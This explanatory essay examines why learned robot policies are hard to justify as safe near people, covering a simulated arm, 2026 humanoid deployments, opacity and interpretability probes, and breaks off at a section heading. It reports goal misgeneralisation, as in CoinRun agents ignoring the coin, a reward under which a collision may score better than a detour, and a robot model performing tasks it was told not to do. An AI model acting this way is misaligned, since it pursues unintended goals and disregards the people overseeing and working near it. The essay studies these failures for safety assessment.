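# Opaque reinforcement learning policies and the safety of people near robots

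## Robots that learn by trial and error, and what must be shown before they work near people

Reinforcement learning is a method for producing computer programs by trial and error. Engineers define a numerical reward instead of writing down what the program should do. They let the program try actions, more or less at random at first, and keep adjusting it so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. In robotics, the learned program, called a policy, is usually a neural network. It turns what the robot senses into its next movement through a long chain of simple arithmetic with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers.

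Robots have learned by trial and error to open doors, stack boxes and play table tennis. The policies they learn are opaque, meaning that an engineer can print out every number in the network and still not know why the arm swung left instead of right. With a conventional industrial robot, the programmer can point to the line of code that makes the arm stop when a gate opens. A learned policy has no such line, but a safety engineer or assessor must still decide whether people may work beside the robot.

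### How an arm learns to reach around a person

*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) describes a simulation in which a robot arm with six joints stands on a workbench. A simulated person walks up to the bench and works there with a wrench. The arm has to move from a fixed starting posture to a randomly chosen goal posture without hitting the person.

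Reinforcement learning divides this into steps. At each step the program receives a description of the situation, called the state. For this arm, the state consists of about thirty numbers that give the angle and speed of every joint, the goal angles, the position of the arm's tip, and the positions of the person's wrists and head relative to that tip. The state does not include the person's elbows or torso, or anything the arm may be holding.

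The policy outputs an action made up of six numbers between −1 and 1, one per joint. The software multiplies each number by 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) and adds the result to the joint's current angle to set a new target posture. The arm receives a new target every 200 milliseconds, or sooner if it has already reached the last one. Joints move at up to 2 radians per second, so a joint at full speed can only just complete the largest permitted change in 200 milliseconds, and the arm need not stop between targets.

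The trained policy chooses only the target. A conventional planner written by people works out the path to it, within fixed limits on speed and acceleration. A safety shield, a separate program also written by people, checks each stretch of movement and replaces it if it could be unsafe.

The reward is as plain as it could be. The arm gets 0 for reaching the goal and −1 for every step that does not. What the training tries to increase is the sum of rewards over time, and the expected sum from a given state onward is the value of that state:

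$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

The average covers everything that could happen if the arm starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. The factor $\gamma$, 0.99 for this arm, makes later rewards count slightly less. An arm that receives ten penalties of −1 before it reaches the goal has a discounted total of about −9.6, and one that receives twenty has about −18.2. Training therefore favours quick routes without anyone having to specify one.

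This reward contains no term for the person. A collision ends the attempt (the "episode"), and Thumm and Althoff consider a separate penalty for collisions not strictly necessary. Whether they are right depends on how the training code treats what follows the end of an episode. If the code counts everything afterward as zero, an arm that hits someone after five steps scores about −4.9, which is better than the score for a careful detour of twenty steps. If the code instead estimates a value for the state after the crash, that advantage may vanish. Thumm and Althoff tried a heavy collision penalty on a version of the arm without the shield, which hit the simulated person in roughly a fifth of its episodes, and found no improvement. More generally, because the reward is a single number, enough time saved elsewhere can offset a penalty for hitting someone.

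The training algorithm, soft actor-critic, works with two kinds of network. One is the policy (the actor). The other, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow if the arm takes a given action in a given state. For the first 5,000 steps the arm moves at random, and every step goes into a memory that holds up to a million of them. The algorithm then repeatedly draws 128 stored steps and makes two small adjustments. It moves the critic's estimate for each step closer to the reward received plus $\gamma$ times the estimate for the state that followed. And it shifts the policy towards actions that the critic rates highly. A bonus for randomness keeps the policy from settling too soon on one way of moving, so that the full quantity to increase is

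$$J(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(s_t, a_t) + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\right]$$

where $\mathcal{H}$, the entropy, measures how widely the policy spreads its choices in a state and $\alpha$, here 0.2, sets the weight of the bonus.

An arm that moves at random almost never reaches the goal posture, and a learner that has only ever received a reward of −1 cannot tell which actions are better. Thumm and Althoff address this with a known technique, hindsight experience replay. For each stored step, the algorithm adds four copies that replace the goal with a posture the arm reached later in the episode, so a failed attempt at one goal can serve as a successful attempt at another.

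The policy and its training are both very small by 2026 standards. The policy has three inner layers of 64 units and roughly 11,000 adjustable numbers. Training takes at most 600,000 steps, or about 33 hours of arm movement, and the simulator runs about five times faster than real time.

Training in a simulator protects people as well as saving time. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* that a robot which learns without a model of its surroundings cannot avoid a destructive action unless it has already tried that action or a similar one. Soft actor-critic learns this way, so an arm trained with it must hit many people before it learns to go around them, and those collisions should happen in simulation.

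After training, engineers copy the network onto a real robot, where what was true in the simulator may no longer be true. The simulated person replays a motion-capture recording of a single scene. For variety, the program shifts the recording by up to 20 centimetres in each direction and delays its start by up to a second. This person never reacts to the arm or comes to the bench for another purpose. The simulated arm is also given the exact positions of the person's wrists and head, while a real one would rely on cameras that lag and lose track. Gu and colleagues call discrepancies between simulation and reality inevitable. Thumm and Althoff's paper leaves trials on real robots to future work.

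### Learned robots at work in late 2026

The robots that made news in 2026 mostly run on far larger networks, which commonly learn by imitation as well as by trial and error. In imitation, people steer the robot through a task, often by remote control, and training adjusts the network until it reproduces what they did. Vision-language-action models are large networks that take camera images and a spoken or written instruction and output robot movements. Developers rely heavily on imitation to train these models and sometimes refine them afterwards with reinforcement learning. Robots tend to learn walking and balance through reinforcement learning in simulation, because a person with a joystick can't demonstrate how dozens of joints should move to recover from a stumble.

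Google DeepMind announced a new vision-language-action model on 10 November 2026. According to the company's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, the model controls machines from table-top arms to entire humanoids, including their balance. Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 used it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, to pick metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), reported a 96 percent success rate and noted that DeepMind had disclosed neither the number of trials nor how long they lasted.

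The missing number matters. Twenty-four successes in 25 attempts would make 96 percent, and would be compatible with a true failure rate of anything from a fraction of a percent to about 20 percent. With 960 successes in 1,000 the range shrinks to between roughly 3 and 5 percent. Results on single tasks vary a good deal too. 智东西, in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), listed 93 percent for closing the lid of a toolbox, 75 percent for taking down a hanging cup and 52 percent for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. (An earlier model had managed 0, 29 and 0 percent.)

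None of these figures measures safety. A robot can drop a bracket without harming anyone, or deliver every bracket correctly while its elbow passes through the space where a fitter is about to lean. ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a test that DeepMind released alongside the model, has a similar limit. It contains several hundred harmful requests disguised as ordinary ones, and 凤凰网 reported that Gemini 4 Argon, a different model from the one that moves the robot, resisted 99.5 percent of them. The result is encouraging, but a robot can also hit someone with its arm while following a harmless instruction.

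At Mercedes-Benz, a reasoning model tracked the job as a whole and a second network, Gemini Robotics 2.5, moved the arms and hands. When DeepMind released the previous generation in July, Parada (2026) explained in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that the reasoning model could also detect people nearby and stop the robot safely if someone came too close. A trained network can therefore help protect people, and anyone who relies on it to do so has two opaque components to justify. Parada adds that DeepMind combines such measures with traditional physical safety measures, which do not depend on learning. Parada does not say how much of the models' skill comes from reinforcement and how much from imitation. A version that runs on the robot itself typically adapts to a new two-armed body from fewer than 200 examples, which sounds like imitation.

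On 15 September, Agility Robotics, a company in Salem, Oregon, unveiled the Digit 5, a legged humanoid designed to work without the physical barriers that earlier models required. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes AI algorithms and new sensors that detect people nearby, after which the robot stops or sits down. A software-based safety mechanism governs the response in real time. The report does not specify which of these parts were trained and which were written by hand, so an assessor would have to ask.

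Agility also cites more than 65,000 hours of operation at customers' sites, which include Schaeffler, GXO Logistics and Toyota's Canadian plants. This is a respectable record of reliability, but it is weak evidence of how safe the robots are when people can walk right up to them. The older robots worked behind barriers, and the one that appeared in September cannot have added many hours to the total.

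Counterpoint Research, a market-research firm, counted shipments of more than 16,000 humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 since January. Most of the growth came from robots that serve customers in parks, shops and other public places, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). These totals are uncertain. For the first half of the year, Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 robots worldwide and a second firm counted 19,100, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone, according to ChinaTechNews's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). Shipment figures also don't show how many of the robots run on learned policies or how close they come to people. Still, more humanoids seem to be going to public places, where the people near them have no safety training or helmets and may be young children.

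Reinforcement learning and imitation learning both produce a network that nobody can read, so the difference between them matters less than one might expect when justifying a robot's use near people. It does matter that imitation starts from human demonstrations, because people mostly move in ways that other people find normal. A robot that learns by trial and error will settle on any movement that earns reward, including movements that no human teacher would have thought to show or forbid.

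### How a robot hurts somebody

Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most concentrate on physical safety. Recent work in this area emphasises avoiding collisions, building robots that give way on contact, and coping with hardware failures and falls. There are other hazards too, and they call for different defences.

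Impact is the most familiar hazard. If one joint of the example arm turns at its limit of 2 radians per second, a point a metre from that joint moves at 2 metres per second, a fast walking pace. Several joints turning together can move it faster. The harm depends on the arm's speed, the mass behind the blow and the part of the body it hits, since a blow that would bruise a forearm can blind an eye.

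Moving slowly gives little protection against clamping. An arm that presses a hand against the workbench does damage through sustained force, and if the arm freezes, the hand stays trapped. Stopping early is nearly always the right response to impact, but with clamping the arm may need to back away.

The danger also depends on what the robot is holding. The same movement can be harmless with a foam block in the gripper and dangerous with a screwdriver. The example arm's thirty numbers don't distinguish between the two objects, so the policy would make the same movement with either.

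Legged robots can also fall on people. They need power to stay upright, so cutting the power, which makes most machines safe, may bring down the robot and its load. The Digit 5 can carry about 50 pounds (23 kilograms).

Finally, a robot can do harm without touching anyone. It can drop a part on a foot, spill something hot, or startle a worker into the path of a forklift. DeepMind's tests of Gemini Robotics 2.5 included serving food with tongs and pipetting liquids, and a robot that pipettes the wrong liquid may do more damage than one that bumps into the technician. This kind of harm is the hardest to guard against from outside. A program can measure the distance or force between an arm and a person and intervene at a threshold, but there is no comparable measurement for whether the robot has picked the wrong liquid. To catch that error, somebody has to know what the task was and how the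 robot interpreted it.

### Giving reasons in advance

Before the robot starts work, someone must therefore give reasons why its actions will be acceptable in situations that nobody has tried. The untried situations make this hard. Testing the example arm at every combination of just ten settings for each of its thirty inputs would take $10^{30}$ tests, against at most $6 \times 10^{5}$ steps in the whole of training. Nobody needs to try them all, because many combinations are physically impossible and a policy usually does similar things in similar situations. But the engineer still has to know how similar two situations must be for the policy to behave similarly in both. An engineer can look up where the behaviour changes in a hand-written rule, but in a learned policy the boundaries lie somewhere in 11,000 numbers, or in several billion.

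The reasons to believe a robot is safe can come from inside the network, if somebody finds a way to read it or explain its actions. An engineer can also replace the network with a policy that people can read or a computer can prove correct. A third option is to leave the policy opaque and base the safety argument on a check on each movement, a dependable way to stop, monitoring during operation, and tests beforehand. These approaches support claims of quite different strength, and most real justifications will need more than one.

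Gu and colleagues divide safe robot learning into three stages, according to what the robot has to achieve. In the first, safe exploration, the robot gathers experience without damaging itself or its surroundings. The methods they review all require something beforehand, such as an accurate model of the robot or a starting policy that is already safe. A person can stand by and intervene, but for complex tasks this takes too much labour to be practical. The second stage, safety value alignment, concerns where the training signal comes from. Software can detect a collision by itself, but people have to judge whether a self-driving car should cut into a queue to save time, and someone has to turn that judgement into a signal the robot can learn from.

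The third stage is safe collaboration, in which robot and person work towards a shared goal. Gu and colleagues found limited evidence for it in 2023. In one study they discuss, a robot learned to help a person with packaging, but the researchers examined only one scenario, used a highly engineered reward, and did not test the policy in the real world or with people it had not trained on. The lack of tests with new people is a serious gap for anyone who wants to put a robot into a shop.

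On this account, the three stages are connected by information that flows in both directions. The robot learns from people's reactions, and people learn from the robot what it is about to do and why. Gu and colleagues see four open challenges to achieving this. The robot has to withstand wrong signals that people give by mistake or on purpose. It has to learn from little interaction with people, because that interaction is expensive. It also has to adapt to surroundings that range from fully known and stable to completely unknown. They think safety is achievable in known, stable surroundings, for instance when a robot grasps an object in a static scene, but a workbench with a person at it is not static. Finally, the robot has to be transparent, which they define as explaining its decisions to people and exposing its internal state.

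Gu and colleagues' paper proposes a research programme and reports no experiments. It asks for transparency mainly so that the person next to the robot can give better feedback. A safety assessor needs an account of the robot's behaviour that still holds when nobody is there to ask. Both needs face the same obstacle. Gu and colleagues suggest that a robot that is uncertain about its decision could show this with a hesitant gesture, as a person would. The gesture would be useful only if someone had first found out where in the network the uncertainty is and whether it is related to what the arm does next.

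## Why the inside of a learned policy is hard to read

*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) defines opacity as the difficulty, and sometimes the impossibility, of understanding why an AI system makes its decisions. The example arm's policy is opaque in this sense, even though nobody has hidden anything in it and a computer can reproduce its calculations exactly.

### What else people call opacity

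People use "opaque" for several other problems, which have different remedies. Jenna Burrell drew the best-known distinctions in a 2016 article. According to *Data over dialogue* (2025), an essay on AI in medicine, her three types are intentional concealment, technical illiteracy and cognitive mismatch. In intentional concealment, a manufacturer has the program or the training data and won't show them. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) calls opacity that comes from power structures "shallow", and a contract or a law can end it. Technical illiteracy means that the reader lacks training, and the remedy is to hire someone who has it. Cognitive mismatch is what makes the arm's policy opaque, and it remains even when a trained reader has the program and all the training data. Training a policy adjusts thousands of numbers together, while people reason about a few things at a time and mostly in words.

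A manufacturer may be right that nobody can explain a neural network, but may also be withholding the reward function, the list of training scenes and the record of failures in simulation. People can read all of these, so an assessor should ask for them.

Randomness and opacity are separate properties. A robot that rolled a die to choose between left and right would be random but easy to understand. The arm's policy outputs a mean and a spread for each joint, and during training the program draws the movement at random from that range. Engineers can switch this off after training and always use the mean. The arm then does the same thing whenever it receives the same thirty numbers, but its policy is as opaque as before.

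*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lists unpredictability and opacity as separate problems, and a system can have one without the other. Anyone can understand how a roulette wheel works and still be unable to say where the ball will land. An opaque robot arm that has taken the same route ten thousand times is easy to predict as long as nothing about the bench changes.

Size is harder to separate from cognitive mismatch. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that a person competent to understand a machine in principle may fail in practice because it has too many connections to go through. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) lists "scale and complexity" as one of Burrell's three sources of opacity, in place of cognitive mismatch. The distinction hardly matters for a model with billions of weights,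 but it does matter for the example arm, whose network nobody can read even though it is small enough to print.

### The arithmetic of one swing to the left

The arm's thirty inputs feed the first of three layers of 64 units, and the third layer feeds the twelve outputs, six means and six spreads. Every connection has a weight and every unit has one further number, an offset, so the total is

$$(30 \cdot 64 + 64) + (64 \cdot 64 + 64) + (64 \cdot 64 + 64) + (64 \cdot 12 + 12)$$
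$$= 1{,}984 + 4{,}160 + 4{,}160 + 780 = 11{,}084.$$

At 500 to a page, the numbers fill 23 pages. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the products and its offset, and applies a simple bend to the result. The commonest bend replaces negative sums with zero:

$$h_j = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i + b_j\Big)$$

Suppose the output for the joint that turns the whole arm is −0.7, which puts the arm's next target 16 degrees to the left. The engineer can list the 64 contributions that produced the −0.7 and may find that most of it came from unit 12 in the last layer. But unit 12 has no name, and it was active because of 64 other units, which were active because of 64 more.

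An engineer can trace the calculation back to the inputs by hand or with a short program. If the network uses the common ReLU activation, which turns negative values into zero, the result is a weighted sum of the thirty inputs, such as the height of the right wrist and the speed of the third joint. This formula is exact, but it holds only while the same units stay above zero, and a small change in the scene can switch some of them on or off. Sixty-four units can divide a space of thirty dimensions into as many as $6.5 \times 10^{18}$ regions, each with its own formula, before the second and third layers divide it further. A trained policy will visit only a tiny share of these regions, but the engineer still doesn't know how far the formula for one instant applies beyond it.

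### Numbers without names, outputs without words

A programmer who writes a variable called "distance to person" decides what that number represents. Training instead changes weights in ways expected to raise the reward, and nothing in that process requires each unit to represent only one thing. A unit can respond partly to a wrist coming close and partly to the goal being near, and this works well enough if later layers can separate the two.

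A unit's position within its layer carries no information, because swapping two units, together with all their connections, does not change what the network computes. A layer of 64 units can be ordered in about $10^{89}$ ways, so two networks could behave identically with almost none of their weights in the same place.

Larger robot models show the same mixing and spreading. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) silenced single features. Each feature was a pattern of internal activity that a separate method had matched to a concept, such as an object or a motion. In 28 to 92 percent of the combinations of concept and task, the robot's success did not change. They interpret this as a sign that the models store a concept redundantly, across many features. An engineer who finds one place where a network represents "hand" therefore cannot rule out others.

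Robot policies are also hard to read because they output movements instead of words. Researchers can often name a piece of a language model's internal activity by the words it promotes. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) explain that this doesn't carry over to robots, because an action means something only after many correct later steps. The example arm outputs six joint targets. A target a few degrees further left than expected could be a mistake, a detour around a hand or the start of a longer manoeuvre, and the six numbers look alike in all three cases. OpenVLA, one of the models in Jin and colleagues' experiments, outputs tokens as a language model does, but each action takes seven tokens, and each token picks one of 256 steps on a scale rather than a word.

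### Reasons that lie in the future and the past

A hand-written rule usually contains its own reason: if a person is within half a metre, slow down. A policy that learns by trial and error prefers an action because of what tended to follow it, perhaps much later. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the update rule of Q-learning, a simpler relative of the arm's algorithm. With $\eta$ for the size of each adjustment, it reads

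$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big].$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the kind of estimate the arm's critic makes, $r$ is the reward just received and $s'$ is the state that followed. The effect of a blocked path forty steps ahead thus spreads back to earlier estimates over many updates, and by the time it reaches the action "swing left now", it is part of a single number. From an estimate of −10 for left and −18 for right, an engineer can tell that the program rated left as quicker, but not whether the reason was, say, a person in the way on the right or a joint close to its limit.

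Training also takes distant penalties into account. With the arm's discount factor of 0.99, a penalty fifty steps away, or about ten seconds, still counts for 61 percent of an immediate one. The finished robot doesn't need the critic, so engineers can install the policy alone, which contains the preference for left without even the critic's estimate that produced it.

Memory adds a cause from the other direction. The example arm has none, but many robots can't see everything that matters at once, and Saulières lists recurrent networks as a common choice for such cases. A recurrent network carries a set of numbers, the hidden state $h$, from each step to the next:

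$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t = g(h_t),$$

where $o_t$ is what the robot senses at time $t$ and $a_t$ is what it does. Imagine that a fitter crouches behind a pallet and a robot with memory slows down for a few seconds. The cameras now see the same empty floor as on a quiet morning, and the reason for the slow movement sits in $h$. An investigator who has only the camera footage from that moment can't reproduce the movement. A tester can't simply put such a robot into a situation either, and has to recreate what came before it.

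Apart from how the finished numbers produce an action, it is also hard to explain why training produced these numbers and not others. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this difficulty learning opacity, and observes that it remains even with full access to the learning process, so secrecy can't be the cause. The problem is particularly bad in reinforcement learning, because the policy's own behaviour determines the data it learns from.

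Suppose the example arm happens to hit the person a few times on the right in its first hour of training. It begins to favour the left, gathers little further experience on the right, and never learns that the right is usually clear. When it swings left months later, those early collisions are the reason. If a model is trained on a fixed set of labelled photographs, a researcher can remove one photograph, train again and see what changed. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes why this approach fails in reinforcement learning, where each experience changes the policy and the changed policy collects different experiences.

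Hu and colleagues get around the problem by looking at one round of training at a time, during which the data stay fixed. They score each stored step by whether training on it changed the network's parameters in a direction that also made a chosen action more likely. In a driving simulation, they followed how a policy learned to slow down behind another car. Early on, the influential experiences were ones in which slowing had seemed beneficial or another action had not, whatever the traffic. Later, they were mostly experiences of following a car closely. Towards the end, the scores shrank to noise. This helps explain how a habit forms, but it leaves out how an experience affects the data that later policies gather. Hu and colleagues warn that the error from ignoring this effect may grow exponentially over the rounds.

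*RL-IF* (2026) extends the idea across rounds, to how the whole course of training would have differed without a given experience. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) shows that "without" can mean two things when a learner shapes its own data. An investigator can delete the experience from the log and keep everything that came later, or suppose that it never happened and that the robot went on to do other things. For the example arm, the investigator may not have the data to do either. Its training can produce about three million stored entries, counting the copies with substituted goals, but its memory holds one million, so the earliest experiences are lost unless somebody saved them separately.

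### What the reward leaves open

The reward function is the only part of the process that people wrote and can read, but it records only what was rewarded in training. It does not show which rule the policy follows, because several different rules may have earned the same reward.

Suppose a robot arm watches a bench through a camera and remembers the last few images. (The example arm would not work here because its inputs give the person's position but not their speed.) In every training scene, someone stands at the bench and works with both hands. One possible policy avoids people, and another avoids anything that moves at wrist height. Because people's hands are the only things that move at wrist height in training, both policies take the same detours and collect exactly the same reward. Further training on these scenes will therefore not favour either policy.

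When someone sits at the bench and holds a part still while the glue sets, the policy that avoids people goes around them. The policy that avoids moving objects detects no motion and takes the short route through the person's forearms. It does so smoothly and at full speed, because nothing has gone wrong by the standard it was trained on.

In the recordings used for the example arm, the person always works within about 20 centimetres of the same spot, so a policy that had only learned to avoid that part of the bench might have done nearly as well as one that responds to people.

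*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this kind of failure. The paper defines goal misgeneralisation as a policy earning little reward in conditions unlike those of its training because it still acts capably, but as if it were pursuing a different goal. A robot arm that jerks about helplessly in a new scene has lost its skill, which is a different failure and usually easier to notice.

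Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, against a wall. When the researchers then placed it at random, the trained agent still dodged the obstacles expertly, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Going right had brought the same reward in training as getting the coin, and was apparently easier to learn.

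A success rate can hide what a policy has learned. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repeat experiment in which a policy trained on 100,000 levels still got the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels, so it seemed to be mediocre at collecting coins. But the baseline got the coin 55.50 percent of the time, since the coin often lies on the way. The small difference may only mean that the trained policy was better at staying alive.

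Two further experiments are closer to what a robot might do. In a maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded a policy for reaching a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, so it had learned the colour and not the shape, although the reward favoured neither. In another maze, the policy was rewarded for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training, and when the researchers made them plentiful, the policy routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

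They also found that in CoinRun the actor and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin, so studying a policy's critic may not reveal the policy's goal.

More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for a policy to find them anywhere. For the invented arm, a few scenes with people sitting still might be enough. But somebody has to think of adding those scenes, and of adding others to rule out every other unintended rule that fits the training scenes.

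These were small networks in video games. The evidence is mixed on whether the large robot models of 2026, which are trained on far broader data, learn the sensible rule. Grant and colleagues studied five vision-language-action models, most of which succeed in over 90 percent of attempts on a standard set of simulated household tasks. One of them reliably put a can of soup into a basket, but dropped the soup on the floor when the researchers moved the basket five centimetres to the left. They cite a 2025 benchmark by Zhou and colleagues in which slightly moving the objects cut the success rate of two well-known models to zero and that of a third, π0.5, to 38 percent at best.

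The models also relied on instructions less than their success suggests. When the scene made the task obvious, one model succeeded in 96 percent of attempts with no instruction. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 attempts, slightly more often than when they asked for it normally. The instruction had reached the network, since a probe, a small model trained to read the network's internal activity, could identify the type of instruction with over 99 percent accuracy, but the policy made little use of it. A person near such a robot therefore cannot count on it to respond to a shout of "don't pick that up".

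Grant and colleagues conclude that the models largely replay movements tied to fixed coordinates. They tested this on a real industrial arm by recording the network's internal activity during one task and copying it into the network during another, with the object moved 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded place. In all 50 trials the arm went to the old position. Without the copied activity it went to the new position, so the policy was able to follow the object. The experiment shows that the network contains a movement routine that can run regardless of what is on the table, but not that the policy always works from coordinates.

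Developers had fine-tuned these models on human demonstrations, so the failures did not come from a misunderstood reward. But as in CoinRun, a model can do well in familiar scenes while following a rule that nobody intended. Jin and colleagues similarly conclude from earlier work that a model can succeed at one task without an understanding that carries over to others. In their trial on a real robot, they asked an arm to approach either red or yellow bags of chips and varied which bag lay where, so that the arm could not succeed by replaying a movement. Before accepting a success rate, an assessor can similarly ask which simpler rule would have produced it and whether any test would have detected that rule.

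### From opacity to the problem of justification

None of this makes a learned robot dangerous. An opaque policy may in fact be safer than the hand-written program it replaces. The difficulty is to show that it is, and the argument for thinking this difficult has four premises:

1. A robot near people will meet situations that nobody has tried, and whoever approves it needs reasons to expect acceptable behaviour there as well.
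2. Tests cover some situations, and their results don't extend to the others by themselves.
3. The alternative is to reason from how the mechanism works, which requires a mechanism that people can read.
4. People cannot read the mechanism of a learned policy well enough for this.

If all four are true, neither tests nor reasoning from the mechanism can provide what is needed for approval. But each of the four can be challenged, and the available safety measures are different ways of doing that.

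Safety engineers have long wanted reasons to expect that a system will be safe in situations where it has not been tried. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, generalises from the principles that govern British nuclear safety to argue that people who decide to run a system should understand its risks well enough to accept responsibility for them. On this view, a safety case, the written argument that a system is safe, exists to show that they do. Some philosophers think this standard is too strict. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* describes their position, computational reliabilism, which holds that researchers may believe an AI system's results if the process behind them yields trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody understands that process.

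A good track record can justify some trust in a policy nobody can read, just as people work around forklift drivers without being able to read their brains. Astronomers can accept a method that works most of the time because they can check a result again next week, but that standard is too low for a robot arm that can blind someone. A track record also covers only the conditions in which somebody compiled it. The CoinRun policy had an excellent record until the coin moved. People have long experience of how other people carry a skill from one place to another, so they can expect that a driver who avoids pedestrians is usually not just avoiding moving objects. Nobody has comparable experience with learned policies yet.

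Engineers who rely on testing and certification accept the demand for reasons and address the second premise. If they choose test scenes well and the operator keeps the robot to similar conditions, fewer situations remain untried, and those that do are more like the tested ones. How well a given number of tests supports an argument is a statistical question. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, hold that testing alone is insufficient where very high confidence is required, and that engineers therefore need a thorough understanding of how critical components work inside. The premises about the mechanism concern this understanding.

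Some engineers dispute that the mechanism is unreadable, and try to read the network and explain its individual actions. They don't need to make all of it readable. If they could establish that the hypothetical arm responds to people and not to movement, that finding would apply to many untested scenes. Other engineers accept that the network is unreadable and replace it with a policy that people can understand, such as a short list of rules.

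Computer proofs challenge the third premise, because a program can sometimes establish that a network's output stays within given limits for every input in a given range, without any person understanding the network. Someone must still understand what the proof covers. Bloomfield notes that even when software has been proved correct, it remains open whether the mathematical model applies to the actual system. For example, a correct proof about the positions of two wrists gives no assurance about an elbow that the model leaves out.

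The four premises rest on an unstated assumption that the reasons must concern the policy, and the remaining measures avoid it. A safety shield that checks each movement, or a stop function that works whatever the network does, is a separate and much simpler mechanism, so people can reason about it instead of the policy. A runtime monitor, a program that watches the robot at work and triggers a fallback, reduces how much trouble people must foresee, because it can detect some of it in time. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) argues for this general direction, preferring "safe use of AI" to "safe AI". This is the most promising way around the problem when a simple device can measure the danger. For a harm such as using the wrong liquid, the outside mechanism would have to take the task into account, and it would then likely be a learned network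 too.

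## Reading the network: probes, features and interventions

A policy that avoids people and a policy that avoids anything moving at wrist height can take the same detours in every training scene. Their networks should still differ internally, because only the first policy has to distinguish a person sitting still from a stack of boxes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such differences. They study the numbers that a network's units produce between input and output, whereas a saliency map marks the parts of an input that mattered for one action. They try to establish what these numbers represent and how the policy uses them. If they succeed, the mechanism is easier to read than the argument from opacity assumes.

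### From a guess to a test

Suppose an engineer wants to know which of the two policies controls a camera-guided arm. The engineer must first guess what the network might represent, for instance "a person is within the arm's reach". The engineer then records several thousand moments from the arm's runs, labels each one yes or no, and saves the activity of one layer at that moment as a list of numbers $g$. The recordings must include people who sit still and boxes that move. Otherwise, the labels will separate the two policies no better than the reward did.

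The engineer then trains a probe on the saved lists. The usual kind is linear. It has one list of weights $w_k$ for each possible answer $k$, computes the score

$$l_k = w_k^{\top} g$$

and gives the answer with the highest score. Training adjusts only the probe's weights and leaves the policy alone. Researchers prefer such a simple probe because a powerful one could work out the answer by itself from almost any data.

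Even a linear probe can extract information that the network did not learn to represent. The example arm's inputs include the positions of the person's wrists, and a layer of 64 units with random weights would pass on most of that information, so a probe could find the wrists in an untrained network. To control for this, the engineer trains a second probe on a network with random weights, or on the raw inputs, and counts only how much better the first probe performs.

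A good margin shows only that the information is in the network. Later layers may not use it, and the probe may have picked up something that merely accompanies the concept, such as the chair people sit on. For instance, Grant and colleagues' probes identified the type of instruction almost perfectly in models whose actions depended little on the instruction. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examined one of those models, π0.5, layer by layer. The layers where activity changed when the researchers altered the instruction did not match the layers where language affected the predicted action.

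*Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) tested models that answer questions about diagrams. Further training improved the answers, but the information that probes could decode stayed largely the same, perhaps because the models had learned to use information they already contained. An update could likewise change how a robot behaves around people without changing a probe's score.

So the engineer has to intervene. The weights $w_k$ also give a direction, the one in which the activity must move for the probe to answer $k$. While the policy runs, the engineer adds a multiple of them:

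$$g' = g + \alpha\, w_k$$

Before intervening, the engineer writes down the expected result. If the policy uses its representation of a person, the arm should go around an empty chair as if somebody were sitting in it. Changing the network's activations by the same amount in a random direction should not have this effect. This comparison is essential because a large enough disturbance anywhere in the network will change the arm's movement somehow.

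### A box-pushing program that looks ahead

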